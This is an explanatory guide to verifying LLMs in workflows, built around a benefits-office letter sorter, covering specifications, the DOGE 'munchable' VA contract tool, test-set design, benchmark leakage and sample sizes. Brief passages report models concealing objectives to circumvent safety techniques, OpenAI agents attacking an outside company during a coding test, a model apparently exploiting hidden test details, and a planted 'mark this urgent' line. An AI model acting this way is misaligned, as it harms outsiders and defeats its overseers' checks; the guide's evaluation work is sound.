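# Verifying that large language models in operational workflows behave as intended

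## What an LLM in a workflow is, and why its developers cannot fully explain it

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Most people know LLMs through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Businesses and public bodies also use them in routine processes to sort post, draft reports, answer customers or issue refunds. Verifying such a system means gathering evidence that it does what the organisation intends. Much of this work resembles testing any other software, but nobody, including the company that trained the model, can fully explain why an LLM gave a particular answer.

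Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, lists healthcare, finance, education and cybersecurity among the fields where LLM deployment has sped up. The companies that make the models also rely on them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research.

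Suppose a benefits office receives 20,000 letters a month. An LLM sends each letter to one of six queues: new claims, changes of circumstances, supporting evidence, payments, appeals, and general enquiries. It also flags letters that need action the same day, such as one from a tenant who faces eviction tomorrow or a parent with no money left for food. About 2% of the letters are this urgent, which is 400 a month, or roughly 19 every working day. The *provider* is the company that trains the model and usually runs it on its own servers. The *deployer*, here the benefits office, builds the model into its own process and is responsible for the result.

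### How a model produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token. The software appends that token to the sequence and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

A short formula converts scores to probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is e^*z*ᵢ divided by the sum of e^*z* over all tokens. Suppose a claimant writes that the office wrongly stopped her money in March, and the instructions ask for a one-word answer. Let "Appeals" score 5, "Payments" 3 and "General" 1, with everything else far below. Their powers of e are about 148, 20 and 2.7, which gives probabilities of about 87%, 12% and a little under 2%. Over a hundred runs, the model would send the same letter to Appeals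 about 87 times and to Payments about 12 times. The 87% is the chance that the model picks Appeals, not a measured chance that Appeals is the right queue. A deployer can often set the model to take the top-scoring token every time, which removes this random choice, though other causes of variation remain.

The model calculates the scores by doing arithmetic on the input and its *weights*, which are billions of learned numbers. The weights start out random. Training software feeds in text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Further training on worked examples and graded answers then makes the model follow instructions. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so when the benefits office writes instructions for its letter sorter, it changes only the model's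 input.

### The workflow around the model

On its own, a model only turns text into text. The *workflow* is the process around it: inputs, instructions, documents, tools, rules, people, and what those people do with the output.

In the benefits office, a scanner turns the paper letter into text. A program places that text below the office's standing instructions, which describe the six queues and say what counts as urgent. A search step may add the current guidance on evictions to the input. The model's output may also include a request to use a tool, which is another program, such as one that checks whether the writer already has an open case. Conventional code runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input as text. A fixed rule checks that the model's answer names one of the six queues and passes the letter to a person if it does not. A caseworker then opens the queue and acts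 on the letter.

Any of these parts can fail even when the model does its own part well. If the scanner drops page two, which contains the eviction date, the tenant could still lose her home even if the model sorts page one perfectly. Vinay, who works in security research at Microsoft, sorts fifteen kinds of failure into three groups, and only one group concerns the model's reasoning. The second concerns the model's input, such as ambiguous instructions or earlier text that drops out because the input has grown too long. The third concerns what happens around and after the model, such as a broken tool, a correctly formatted answer that violates a business rule, or a cheaper model substituted to save money. Vinay stresses that many of these failures raise no error message. The taxonomy draws on earlier literature and does not establish how often each failure occurs in offices like this one,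 but it shows where to look. It also shows that checks have to cover the whole system, with the model as one component.

### Why no line of code explains an answer

Suppose the office had bought a conventional program instead. Its *specification*, the written statement of what the system must do, must not do and must pass to a person, might require it to flag any letter that includes the word "eviction" and a date within the next seven days. A line of code would carry out that rule, and a tester could match the line to the rule. If the program mishandled a letter, a developer could find the line responsible, correct it, and work out which other letters the correction would affect.

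It is also a bad rule, because it misses a letter from a man who says the bailiffs are coming on Thursday. The office wants an LLM because it may well flag his letter, even though nobody wrote a rule about bailiffs. But nobody can point to a line in the LLM that explains why it flagged the letter.

A provider can read every weight in its model and could log every multiplication, but the log would not explain why the letter went to Payments, because the individual numbers do not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions per token, or about 160 trillion for a letter of 800 tokens. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares a model's neurons (its small internal computing units) to letters of the alphabet, most of which have meaning only in combination, and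 adds that nobody knows how this alphabet fits together.

*Interpretability*, the research that explains a model's behaviour from the computations inside it, has identified combinations of neurons that match recognisable concepts. Researchers have found over 30 million of them in one medium-sized Anthropic model, according to an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. He estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more. Researchers have also found a few complete mechanisms. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) traces one from end to end. The mechanism finds the quotation mark that opened a piece of text in a program and closes the text with the same kind. This is about as close as anyone has come to finding the missing line of code, but the researchers had to train a small, unusually simple model to do it, and choosing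 a quotation mark is much easier to explain than judging whether a frightened letter is urgent.

The benefits office has even less access to the model. The model runs on the provider's servers, so the office usually cannot see its weights.

### What the developers say

Developers have been fairly open about not fully understanding their models. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that when a model summarises a financial document, its makers cannot explain precisely why it chooses one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake when it is usually accurate. He contrasted this with a food-delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. He called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. OpenAI gave much the same account seven months later, saying that its staff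 design the rules of training and the model's behaviours emerge from that process.

The statements from 2026 are at least as strong. In May, Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who leads its research on model internals, said in *Address by Christopher Olah* (2026) that people understand an airplane because they designed every part of it, whereas AI models grow and remain in important ways mysterious even to those who train them. In September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that stress-tests its safety methods, as saying that "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard", referring to checks on whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. The October prospectus warned investors that models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability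 to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result", as Nolan reported.

These statements deserve different weights. A prospectus lists whatever might go wrong, since a company that fails to mention a risk can be sued over it later, so "may decline" is not a forecast. Anthropic also has a research programme to promote, and an air of mystery may help its products. What the research teams have chosen to work on is better evidence than the quotations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind in December 2025, described that team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to narrower problems where it could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks and now gives priority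 to work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. These two teams are among the best placed in the world to pursue a full explanation, and both have made it a lower priority for now. Beisbart (2026), an outsider with nothing to sell, also calls AI a technology that humans still struggle to understand fully, in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on what people can know by means of AI.

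In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that researchers misread the early evidence of hopelessly tangled networks, and that they can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. In an image model with a few ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original design. If the hypothesis holds up, the outlook for explanation is much better than the other statements suggest. Even then, knowing what most neurons respond to would not explain to the benefits office why thousands of them together led the model to send a particular letter to Payments.

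In an interview with VentureBeat, the AI researcher Sayash Kapoor warned against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that nobody can responsibly use or regulate a system without fully understanding its insides. Society does not judge most technologies that way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they had good grounds for doing so because they had observed its effects. The argument is sound within limits, and everything a deployer can do depends on it, but it means relying entirely on observing what the model does. For some uses, observation is not enough. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where the law requires an explainable decision and therefore rules out an opaque model. A benefits office has a similar reason to let the model sort the letters and leave the decisions on claims to caseworkers.

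### Verification and validation

If the office has to judge the system by its behaviour, it needs something to compare that behaviour with. Engineers distinguish *verification*, which means checking whether the system meets its specification, from *validation*, which means checking whether it serves its purpose in real use.

A system can pass verification and still fail to serve its purpose. Suppose the specification requires the model to send every letter that mentions an appeal to the appeals queue, and the model does so without error in testing. Many people who want to appeal never use the word. They write that the decision is unfair and ask someone to look again. If those letters go to general enquiries and sit there past the legal deadline, the system has met its specification but defeated its purpose. Further testing against the same specification would not reveal the problem. Somebody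 has to follow real letters to see what happened to the people who wrote them.

Banks have worked under such requirements for years. The consultancy Deloitte describes several layers of validation, including verification, that financial institutions apply to their conventional models. It argues that the documentation for regulators is far harder to produce for LLMs because they are opaque.

### Where the checking gets hard

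An LLM's opacity makes it harder to generalise from tests. If a program's code is readable, a tester can try a few letters and then argue from the code that the program will treat all similar letters the same way. The tester can't make that argument for an LLM, so a passed test is evidence about the letters tested and, if the tester chose them well, statistical evidence about similar ones.

Testers cannot try every possible input when people may write whatever they please. An online form with ten yes-or-no questions has only 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a tester can try them all. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 strings of ten words. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test, and real letters run to hundreds of words, some in poor handwriting and some in two languages. Small changes in phrasing or layout that preserve the meaning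 can also alter a model's output markedly, as can running the model again on the same input. Vinay cites reports of outputs diverging by more than 20 to 30% across repeated runs of multi-step reasoning tasks.

A review of a model can also become outdated quickly. In October 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz published a detailed review of the documents Google had released with its model Gemini 4 Argon. Two weeks after Argon, Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Mowshowitz (2026) conceded in *AI #192* that the news "largely invalidates" his review, though it could still serve as a basis for looking at Carbon. This is only one reviewer's experience, the models followed each other unusually quickly, and users could not yet try Carbon when he wrote. But reviews take time, and they take longer as systems do more. After OpenAI's agents (models that carry out many steps on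 their own) attacked an outside company's systems during a coding test in July 2026, Axios reported that the investigators found so much material that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". A deployer can often stay on an older version for a while, but providers retire versions and sometimes change a hosted model without changing its name. If the benefits office spends three months collecting evidence about its letter sorter and the provider replaces the model in the fourth month, most of that evidence will be about a system the office no longer runs.

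## Stating what the system should do and limiting what it can do

"Sort the post and catch the urgent letters" is a purpose, but nobody can test a system against it because it doesn't define "urgent" or set a limit on mistakes. The office has to turn it into a specification, and should do so before anyone runs a test.

### Choosing what to check

In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had built generative AI into their work. Deciding what to test was difficult because published lists of AI risks are long and many of the tasks had never been automated, so there were few precedents for judging a result good or bad. Some teams started from a full risk framework and rated each item for their own case, which suits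 a regulated business. Others asked what would matter most to the organisation and the people it serves, which is quicker, though the team may have to justify its list later. The organisers did not see the test results, so the pilot shows how practitioners choose tests but provides little evidence of whether they chose well.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) sets out a procedure in which the deployer lists the system's common uses and checks each one against five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and inputs designed to mislead the model. The deployer then rates each risk by severity and likelihood. A risk is more severe when mistakes affect vulnerable people, and more likely when the system accepts free text, acts without a person involved, or produces more output than reviewers can read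 properly.

For the letter sorter, undesirable content hardly matters, because the output is only a queue and a flag. Inaccuracy and bias matter a great deal, since the model may do worse on letters in poor English. Manipulation is also a risk, though an easy one to overlook, as a letter could include a line that tells the model to mark it urgent. IMDA suggests that manipulation could be less of a concern for its worked example, a medical chatbot for internal use. The letter sorter is also used only by staff, but anyone can send it a letter.

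The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also wants organisations to start from their own objectives. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building a customised assessment. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", NIST's term for what the organisation wants to measure. The framework is a draft that was open for comment until October, so these terms may change. Neither NIST nor IMDA offers a universal pass mark, and IMDA says that none exists.

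### A specification for the letter sorter

The benefits office's specification could fit on one page. It needs an *acceptance threshold* for each kind of error, which is the measured level the system must reach before the office may use it. It also needs rules for *escalation*, which means passing a case from the model to a person.

| Part | Requirement | In a month of 20,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
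| Task | Send each letter to one of six queues and flag those that need action the same day | About 400 urgent letters |
| Meaning of "urgent" | Within seven days the writer could lose their home or run out of food, heating or essential medicine | |
| Forbidden | Replying to the writer, changing a case record, deciding a claim | None |
| Escalate | Missing or unreadable pages, letters that fit no queue, any mention of suicide. A person reads these the same day | At most 5%, or 1,000 letters |
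| Missed urgent letters | At most 1 in 100 | 4 of 400 |
| False urgent flags | At most 2% of the other letters | 392 of 19,600 |
| Wrong queue | At most 3% | 600 |

The limits on false flags and escalation are needed because a useless sorter could meet the other thresholds. It could avoid missing urgent letters by flagging every letter, or avoid mistakes by escalating every letter, which would save no work. Overall accuracy is also a poor test, because a sorter that never flags anything is right about urgency 98% of the time.

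The thresholds also depend on how much harm each type of error does. Suppose the office is choosing between two models. Model A misses 4 urgent letters a month and raises 392 false alarms, while Model B misses 12 and raises 100. B makes fewer mistakes in total (112 against 396), but choosing it means that eight more people in trouble wait for help each month, in return for 292 fewer unnecessary readings. A is the better choice if a missed urgent letter is more than 292 ÷ 8, or about 37, times as bad as a false alarm. At five minutes a reading, A takes about three extra hours of staff time for each of those eight people. Most offices would choose A, and under this specification they would have to, because B misses 3 in 100 urgent letters, which is more than the specification allows.

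The same problem arises when a model writes text. The AI Verify Foundation points out that a standard score for summaries may give every fact equal weight, even though omitting the number of polyps could make a summary of a colonoscopy report worthless. It recommends that a subject expert approve how each measure is defined. For example, a "faithfulness" score might require that the source document supports every statement in the summary, or only that it contradicts none of them. A model can meet one of these definitions and fail the other.

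IMDA advises deployers to set thresholds before testing, so that nobody adjusts them to suit the results. A deployer may revise a threshold afterwards if it has a reason, such as a new safeguard later in the workflow. Where no absolute standard exists, IMDA suggests comparing the system with the people who do the job now. The office should therefore find out how often its clerks misdirect letters. If they get 5% wrong, a 3% limit is an improvement, but if they get 1% wrong, the same limit would allow 400 more misdirected letters a month.

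For severe or irreversible harm, IMDA recommends a "hard gate", a threshold that allows no failures in testing. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, runs 1,600 prompts against a chatbot. Its default target is 95% safe responses, but any failure on a high-stakes matter requires investigation whatever the overall score.

A limit of 1 in 100 still allows four people a month to go without urgent help, but no test of a practical size could show that the system misses no urgent letters, and the clerks presumably miss some too. The office can set a stricter requirement for the clearest cases. To pass, the system must flag every test letter that gives an eviction date within seven days. A conventional rule that searches for such dates can back up the model.

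### When experts disagree

All these thresholds depend on somebody knowing the right answer. Suppose two experienced caseworkers each read the month's 20,000 letters and each mark 400 as urgent. They agree on 98% of the letters, but they both marked only 200 as urgent, and each marked another 200 that the other did not. If the office uses one caseworker's answers as the key, a system that perfectly copies the other will appear to miss half of the urgent letters. A test against that key cannot establish whether a system misses 1 in 100.

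A statistic called Cohen's kappa exposes this by allowing for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both people had assigned their labels at random, in the same proportions. Two caseworkers who each flag 2% of letters at random would agree 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.08% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

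People often agree only moderately, even on simple labeling tasks. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of deployed AI systems, reported a kappa of 0.636 when three people labeled each system's field of use, such as finance or healthcare.

Errors in the answer key also make every score less certain. If the key is wrong for 2% of letters and the sorter disagrees with the key on 3%, the sorter's true error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 5%. It is 1% if the sorter was right about every letter the key had wrong, and 5% if it made all the same mistakes as the key, which the test would count as correct. So the office cannot enforce a 3% limit until its key is considerably more accurate.

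The remedy is to have two caseworkers label the same letters independently and then discuss the ones they disagree on. These disagreements often come from gaps in the specification. The letter from the claimant who says the office wrongly stopped her money in March could belong in Payments or Appeals, and the caseworkers may have different habits for sorting such letters. The office can settle this with a rule that letters disputing a decision go to Appeals, because appeals have a legal deadline. A letter should probably count as urgent if either caseworker thinks it is, since missing an urgent letter is worse than wrongly flagging a routine one. Some letters belong in two queues, and the answer key should accept both.

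Two other caseworkers should then apply the new rules to fresh letters to see whether agreement has improved. If they still disagree on 6% of letters, a 3% limit on wrong queues requires the model to match one person's judgement more closely than a colleague can. The office could score the disputed letters separately, but it should not just drop them, because they are probably the hardest and the test would become too easy.

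### The "munchable" contracts

A tool built for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in 2025 shows what happens without a proper specification. The VA runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans. That February, President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days, and the VA had about 76,000. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), his cost-cutting team, assigned the VA review to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government. He started on 17 March and wrote the first version of an LLM tool the next day. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the code and the list of contracts the tool had flagged.

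The tool labelled contracts "munchable" if the VA could cancel them. ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces much of the wording of the tool's instructions. They excluded "Level 0" contracts, meaning direct patient care such as a bedside nurse, and "Level 1" contracts, meaning necessary consultants whose work VA staff could not take over. A contract was munchable if it was "multiple layers removed from veterans care" or if the VA's own employees could easily do the work. The instructions did not explain how to count the layers or what the VA's employees were able to do. One list exempted 17 kinds of audit and inspection, including audits of medical billing. Another marked a range of "soft services" as munchable, including the catch-all "Non-Performing/Non-Essential Contracts".

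The model saw only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which ProPublica puts at about 2,500 words. The opening pages of a contract tend to hold little more than summary information. By then, OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA already had under contract.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, including several for internet service to VA offices, which it classified as layers removed from patient care. It also flagged many audits despite the exemption. In one case, its output described the work as essential to accurate billing and then flagged it as a soft service. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though ProPublica found that some were worth as little as $35,000. Public databases contained the correct values, so the tool didn't need a model to produce them.

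The most revealing error involved a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, the hoists that staff use to move patients safely. The model marked every field it was supposed to extract as "not found". Without enough information, it then classified the contract as administrative support and labelled it "munchable". The instructions had no rule for passing a contract to a person when the text was insufficient, and a one-line rule would have fixed the problem.

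The tool also seems to have been corrected only for flagging too little. Its instructions included clarifications "based on past analysis errors", and ProPublica found that all of them dealt with cases where the model had flagged too little. Lavingia thought that a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. A better model that read whole contracts would have avoided some of the mistakes, but the meaning of "layers removed" would still have been unclear, and two VA purchasing officers might well have interpreted it differently.

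Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and told ProPublica that he would never recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output. He regarded the list as a first sort and said that no contract ended without human review. The VA said its staff reviewed the contracts in several rounds. By June 2025, ProPublica had identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. It is not clear how much the tool's label contributed to those decisions.

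The VA's inspector general later examined the department's contract terminations as a whole. *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026) reports that the VA ended 435 of the 2,210 contract actions examined, worth about $1.1 billion, and kept or reinstated the rest. The figures suggest that people overruled many proposals to cancel, but they don't give an error rate for the tool because the proposals did not necessarily come from it. *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the terminations generally complied with the requirements. But hours for hundreds of reviews leaves only minutes for each contract, which is too little time to catch a ceiling lift described as administrative support.

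### Designs that leave less to verify

A deployer can also reduce what it has to test by making some failures impossible. Scotti, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models* that giving a model examples, reference documents or room to reason makes errors less likely but guarantees nothing about the output. Software can guarantee the output's format by setting the probability of every token that would break it to zero before the model picks each token. If the only valid answers are the six queues and "pass to a person", the letter sorter cannot invent a seventh queue, though it can still choose the wrong one. If the office leaves out "pass to a person", the model will have to pick a queue even for a blank page.

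Permissions can also reduce the amount of testing needed. An instruction never to change a case record needs extensive testing, because the model might ignore it. If the sorter's account can read records but not write to them, the office only has to test the account's permissions.

Pan and colleagues found that such restrictions were common. They surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in live or pilot use, and interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed systems. One agent, which investigated faults, could only read the live system and write bug reports for engineers. Another had the same access rights as the person using it. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with rigorous automated checks.

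In the survey, 68% of these agents also took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Shorter sequences are less likely to include a failure. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, a five-step sequence finishes without a failure about 95% of the time, but a fifty-step sequence does so only about 61% of the time.

The survey reached people largely through the researchers' own networks and events, and it describes practice between April and November 2025. Models have changed since then. The survey also covers only systems that reached users, so it has no abandoned projects for comparison and cannot show that tight limits made these systems succeed, though the teams believed they did. Even with these limits, people still checked the outputs of 74% of the systems for which practitioners described their evaluation methods.

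A more radical option is to take the model out of daily operation. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, use an LLM once, to write a program that then handles every case. A person describes the workflow in a structured file. The model writes short functions, typically 20 to 50 lines long, which slot into code that engineers have already tested. The result must pass four checks before anyone uses it:

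1. A security scan looks for known weaknesses.
2. A syntax check looks for badly formed code.
3. A trial run in an isolated environment shows whether the program completes its task and handles errors.
4. An accuracy check compares its outputs with known right answers.

If the program fails a check, the model tries again with the error message in its input.

Trooskens and colleagues first tried this on 400 tasks that required choosing a software function and filling in its inputs from a plain-language request. The method succeeded on 384, or 96%, and the accuracy check caught all 16 failures before deployment. The programs gave identical results in 100% of repetitions, compared with 95% when the model handled each request itself. Writing the code used 9,600 tokens, compared with 552 for each request the model handled directly, so the method used fewer tokens overall after about 17 requests.

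The second trial used 5,680 invoices in many layouts, with text that scanning had often garbled. Code using only fixed text patterns extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly. When the code could call a model, but only for extraction, the figure rose to 80.0%, the same as the model achieved without the surrounding code. The design therefore made the process easier to inspect but no more accurate on those fields than using the model alone.

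The lead authors work for a company, XY.AI Labs. The method caught every failure largely because the benchmark (a published test for comparing systems) supplied a right answer for every task. A real office has right answers only for the cases it has labelled. Trooskens and colleagues also acknowledge a "specification problem": the method works only if people can describe accurately what they want. For example, a program compiled from the VA's instructions would still have applied the same vague criteria, though consistently.

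Their health insurance example is closer to what the benefits office needs. A model reads a patient's notes and extracts four facts, including body mass index and whether the patient has type 2 diabetes. Code sends implausible blood-sugar values to a person, and a fixed rule then decides whether the insurance covers the drug. The letter sorter could follow the same pattern. The model would extract what the writer stands to lose and by what date, and code would flag the letter if the date fell within seven days. The office could then test the extraction and the rule separately, and trace each flag to a stated fact. This design gives up some of the flexibility that made an LLM attractive. For example, a letter from a disabled man whose only carer left this morning would not be flagged unless someone had included carers in the list of possible losses.

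## Building a test set and working out what a pass proves

To check the sorter against its limits, the office needs a *test set*, a collection of letters that it keeps for this purpose and already knows the right answers for. What a pass proves depends on how many letters the set contains and how the office chose them.

### Choosing the letters

Most of the test set should be a random sample of letters that arrived, preferably over a whole year, because letters about heating in January differ from those that follow a change in benefit rates. If staff pick the letters from memory, they will pick too many textbook cases. The letters should reach the model as they would in daily use, with any scanning errors left in.

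A random sample will contain few of the rarest cases, so the office needs a second collection of letters chosen by staff. It might include letters that mention suicide, letters in two languages, and a letter with a line telling the model to mark it urgent. The office should calculate error rates separately for the two collections, because adding fifty letters chosen for their difficulty to the random sample would make it unrepresentative of the letters the office receives.

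Two caseworkers then label every letter independently, without seeing the sorter's answer. Marking is easy because the output is only a queue and a flag, whereas free text takes much more judgement to mark.

The staff who write the model's instructions also need letters to practise on. If they practise on the test letters, they will add a line to the instructions for each mistake until the sorter gets all of those letters right, and the score will no longer be a good guide to how it handles new letters. A colleague who does not work on the instructions should therefore hold the final test set and release it once. If the sorter fails and the staff fix it, they need fresh letters for the next test.

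The letters should stay out of the provider's training data for the same reason. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes Britain, Japan and the United States, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for independent testers. It recommends keeping questions or answers private, because a model trained on a test may score higher than it would on unseen material. A hosted model has to receive the letters to sort them, but it never needs the answer key, and the contract can forbid the provider to train on the letters. The office also gets 20,000 new letters a month that no model has seen.

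### Why a benchmark score does not carry over

The model with the best benchmark score may not be the best one for a firm's own work, though choosing by score is much cheaper than building a test set. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the usual reasoning, in which a firm chooses a model that scores 87.3 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, over one that scores 84.1. But each score is an average over thousands of questions, many on subjects such as astronomy that are irrelevant to a firm assessing credit applications. The whole three-point lead could come from those subjects.

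Most benchmarks also test a model on its own, without the scanner, the instructions or the search step. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* observes that much current work on AI testing concerns model safety rather than the reliability of complete applications. IMDA accepts public benchmarks if they are well designed and represent the deployer's situation. It recommends no public benchmarks to test for biased decisions or data leaks, because those depend too heavily on the particular use.

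*Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025) gives the example of an agency that buys small drones to search disaster sites. An LLM in each drone turns text messages, most of them transcribed from the operator's speech, into commands. The agency knows nothing about the model or its training data, so all it can do is test the drones before placing a large order. A published set of neatly typed commands would be a poor test because it would leave out the transcription errors.

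To measure how far test questions can be from real use, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared 9,089 real user queries with two well-known sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. On a scale of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and less than 0.06 against the real queries. Some of this distance is intended, since the test prompts are meant to resemble attacks, but passing them is weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

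Benchmarks are useful for drawing up a shortlist. In January 2026 NIST opened a draft guide to them, AI 800-2, for comment. The draft covers choosing a benchmark to fit an objective, running it, and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* names deployers among its main readers. The International Network's document builds on the draft and advises testers to read some of the questions themselves, write down what each benchmark is meant to measure, and check that it is not so easy or so hard that the models all score alike.

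### Leaked questions

A benchmark that fits the task can still give misleading results if the model was trained on the answers. Providers train on text from the web, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how quickly people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets. Even a benchmark with restricted access can get into training indirectly, for example when one model is trained on another's output.

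Training a model on a benchmark can raise its score by a large amount. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six whole benchmarks. The second copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the first, despite having seen fewer examples in total.

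*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looked for leaked test questions in four publicly available base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted a leak only if the model then wrote a different test question that was not in the input, word for word and with its reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and reproduced a misspelling of "example". When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first of the four to last. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5 points. This correction is too harsh as a measure of ability, because the model could probably have solved some of the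 leaked problems anyway.

The same researchers tested two finished models on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions with different requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the alterations may have made the tasks harder. Kimi's response to one task is harder to explain innocently. The task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and when Kimi was asked to list its instructions, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked, which the task had never mentioned.

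One response is to keep the test questions secret. NIST (2026) does this in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July. Organisations submit a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on data the developers never see, then publishes the scores. This removes the most direct route for leaks. But the programme started with only three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and video, and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. NIST plans to add language tasks and to handle sensitive government data, so a benefits office might one day submit its own letters, but NIST would still be testing models and not the office's whole workflow.

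### What a clean run proves

If the sorter catches every urgent letter in the test, how much that proves depends on how many urgent letters there were. Let *p* be the true miss rate, the share of all urgent letters that the sorter would miss in the long run. If the test letters are random and independent draws, the chance of catching one is 1 − *p*, and the chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A sorter that misses 1% of urgent letters would still catch 100 in a row 37% of the time, so a perfect score on 100 letters is weak evidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

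The usual standard, 95% confidence, requires a test that a sorter at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3, and for small *p* the denominator is about −*p*, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a limit of 1%, the exact formula requires 299 urgent letters without a miss.

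The 95% means that a sorter with a miss rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the office's own sorter has a miss rate below 1%, which also depends on what the office had reason to believe about the sorter before the test.

If the office wants to allow one miss, it has to add the chance of exactly one:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

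Allowing one miss takes 473 urgent letters, and allowing two takes 628. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with software that learns by trial and error, shows the required number of trials growing in the same way at a looser standard. Showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

A good sorter is more likely to pass the larger test. One that misses only 1 letter in 1,000 passes the 299-letter test 74% of the time and the 473-letter test 92% of the time. But the office has to choose between the tests in advance. If it starts with 299 letters, sees one miss and then continues to 473 hoping for no more, a sorter at the 1% limit gets two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

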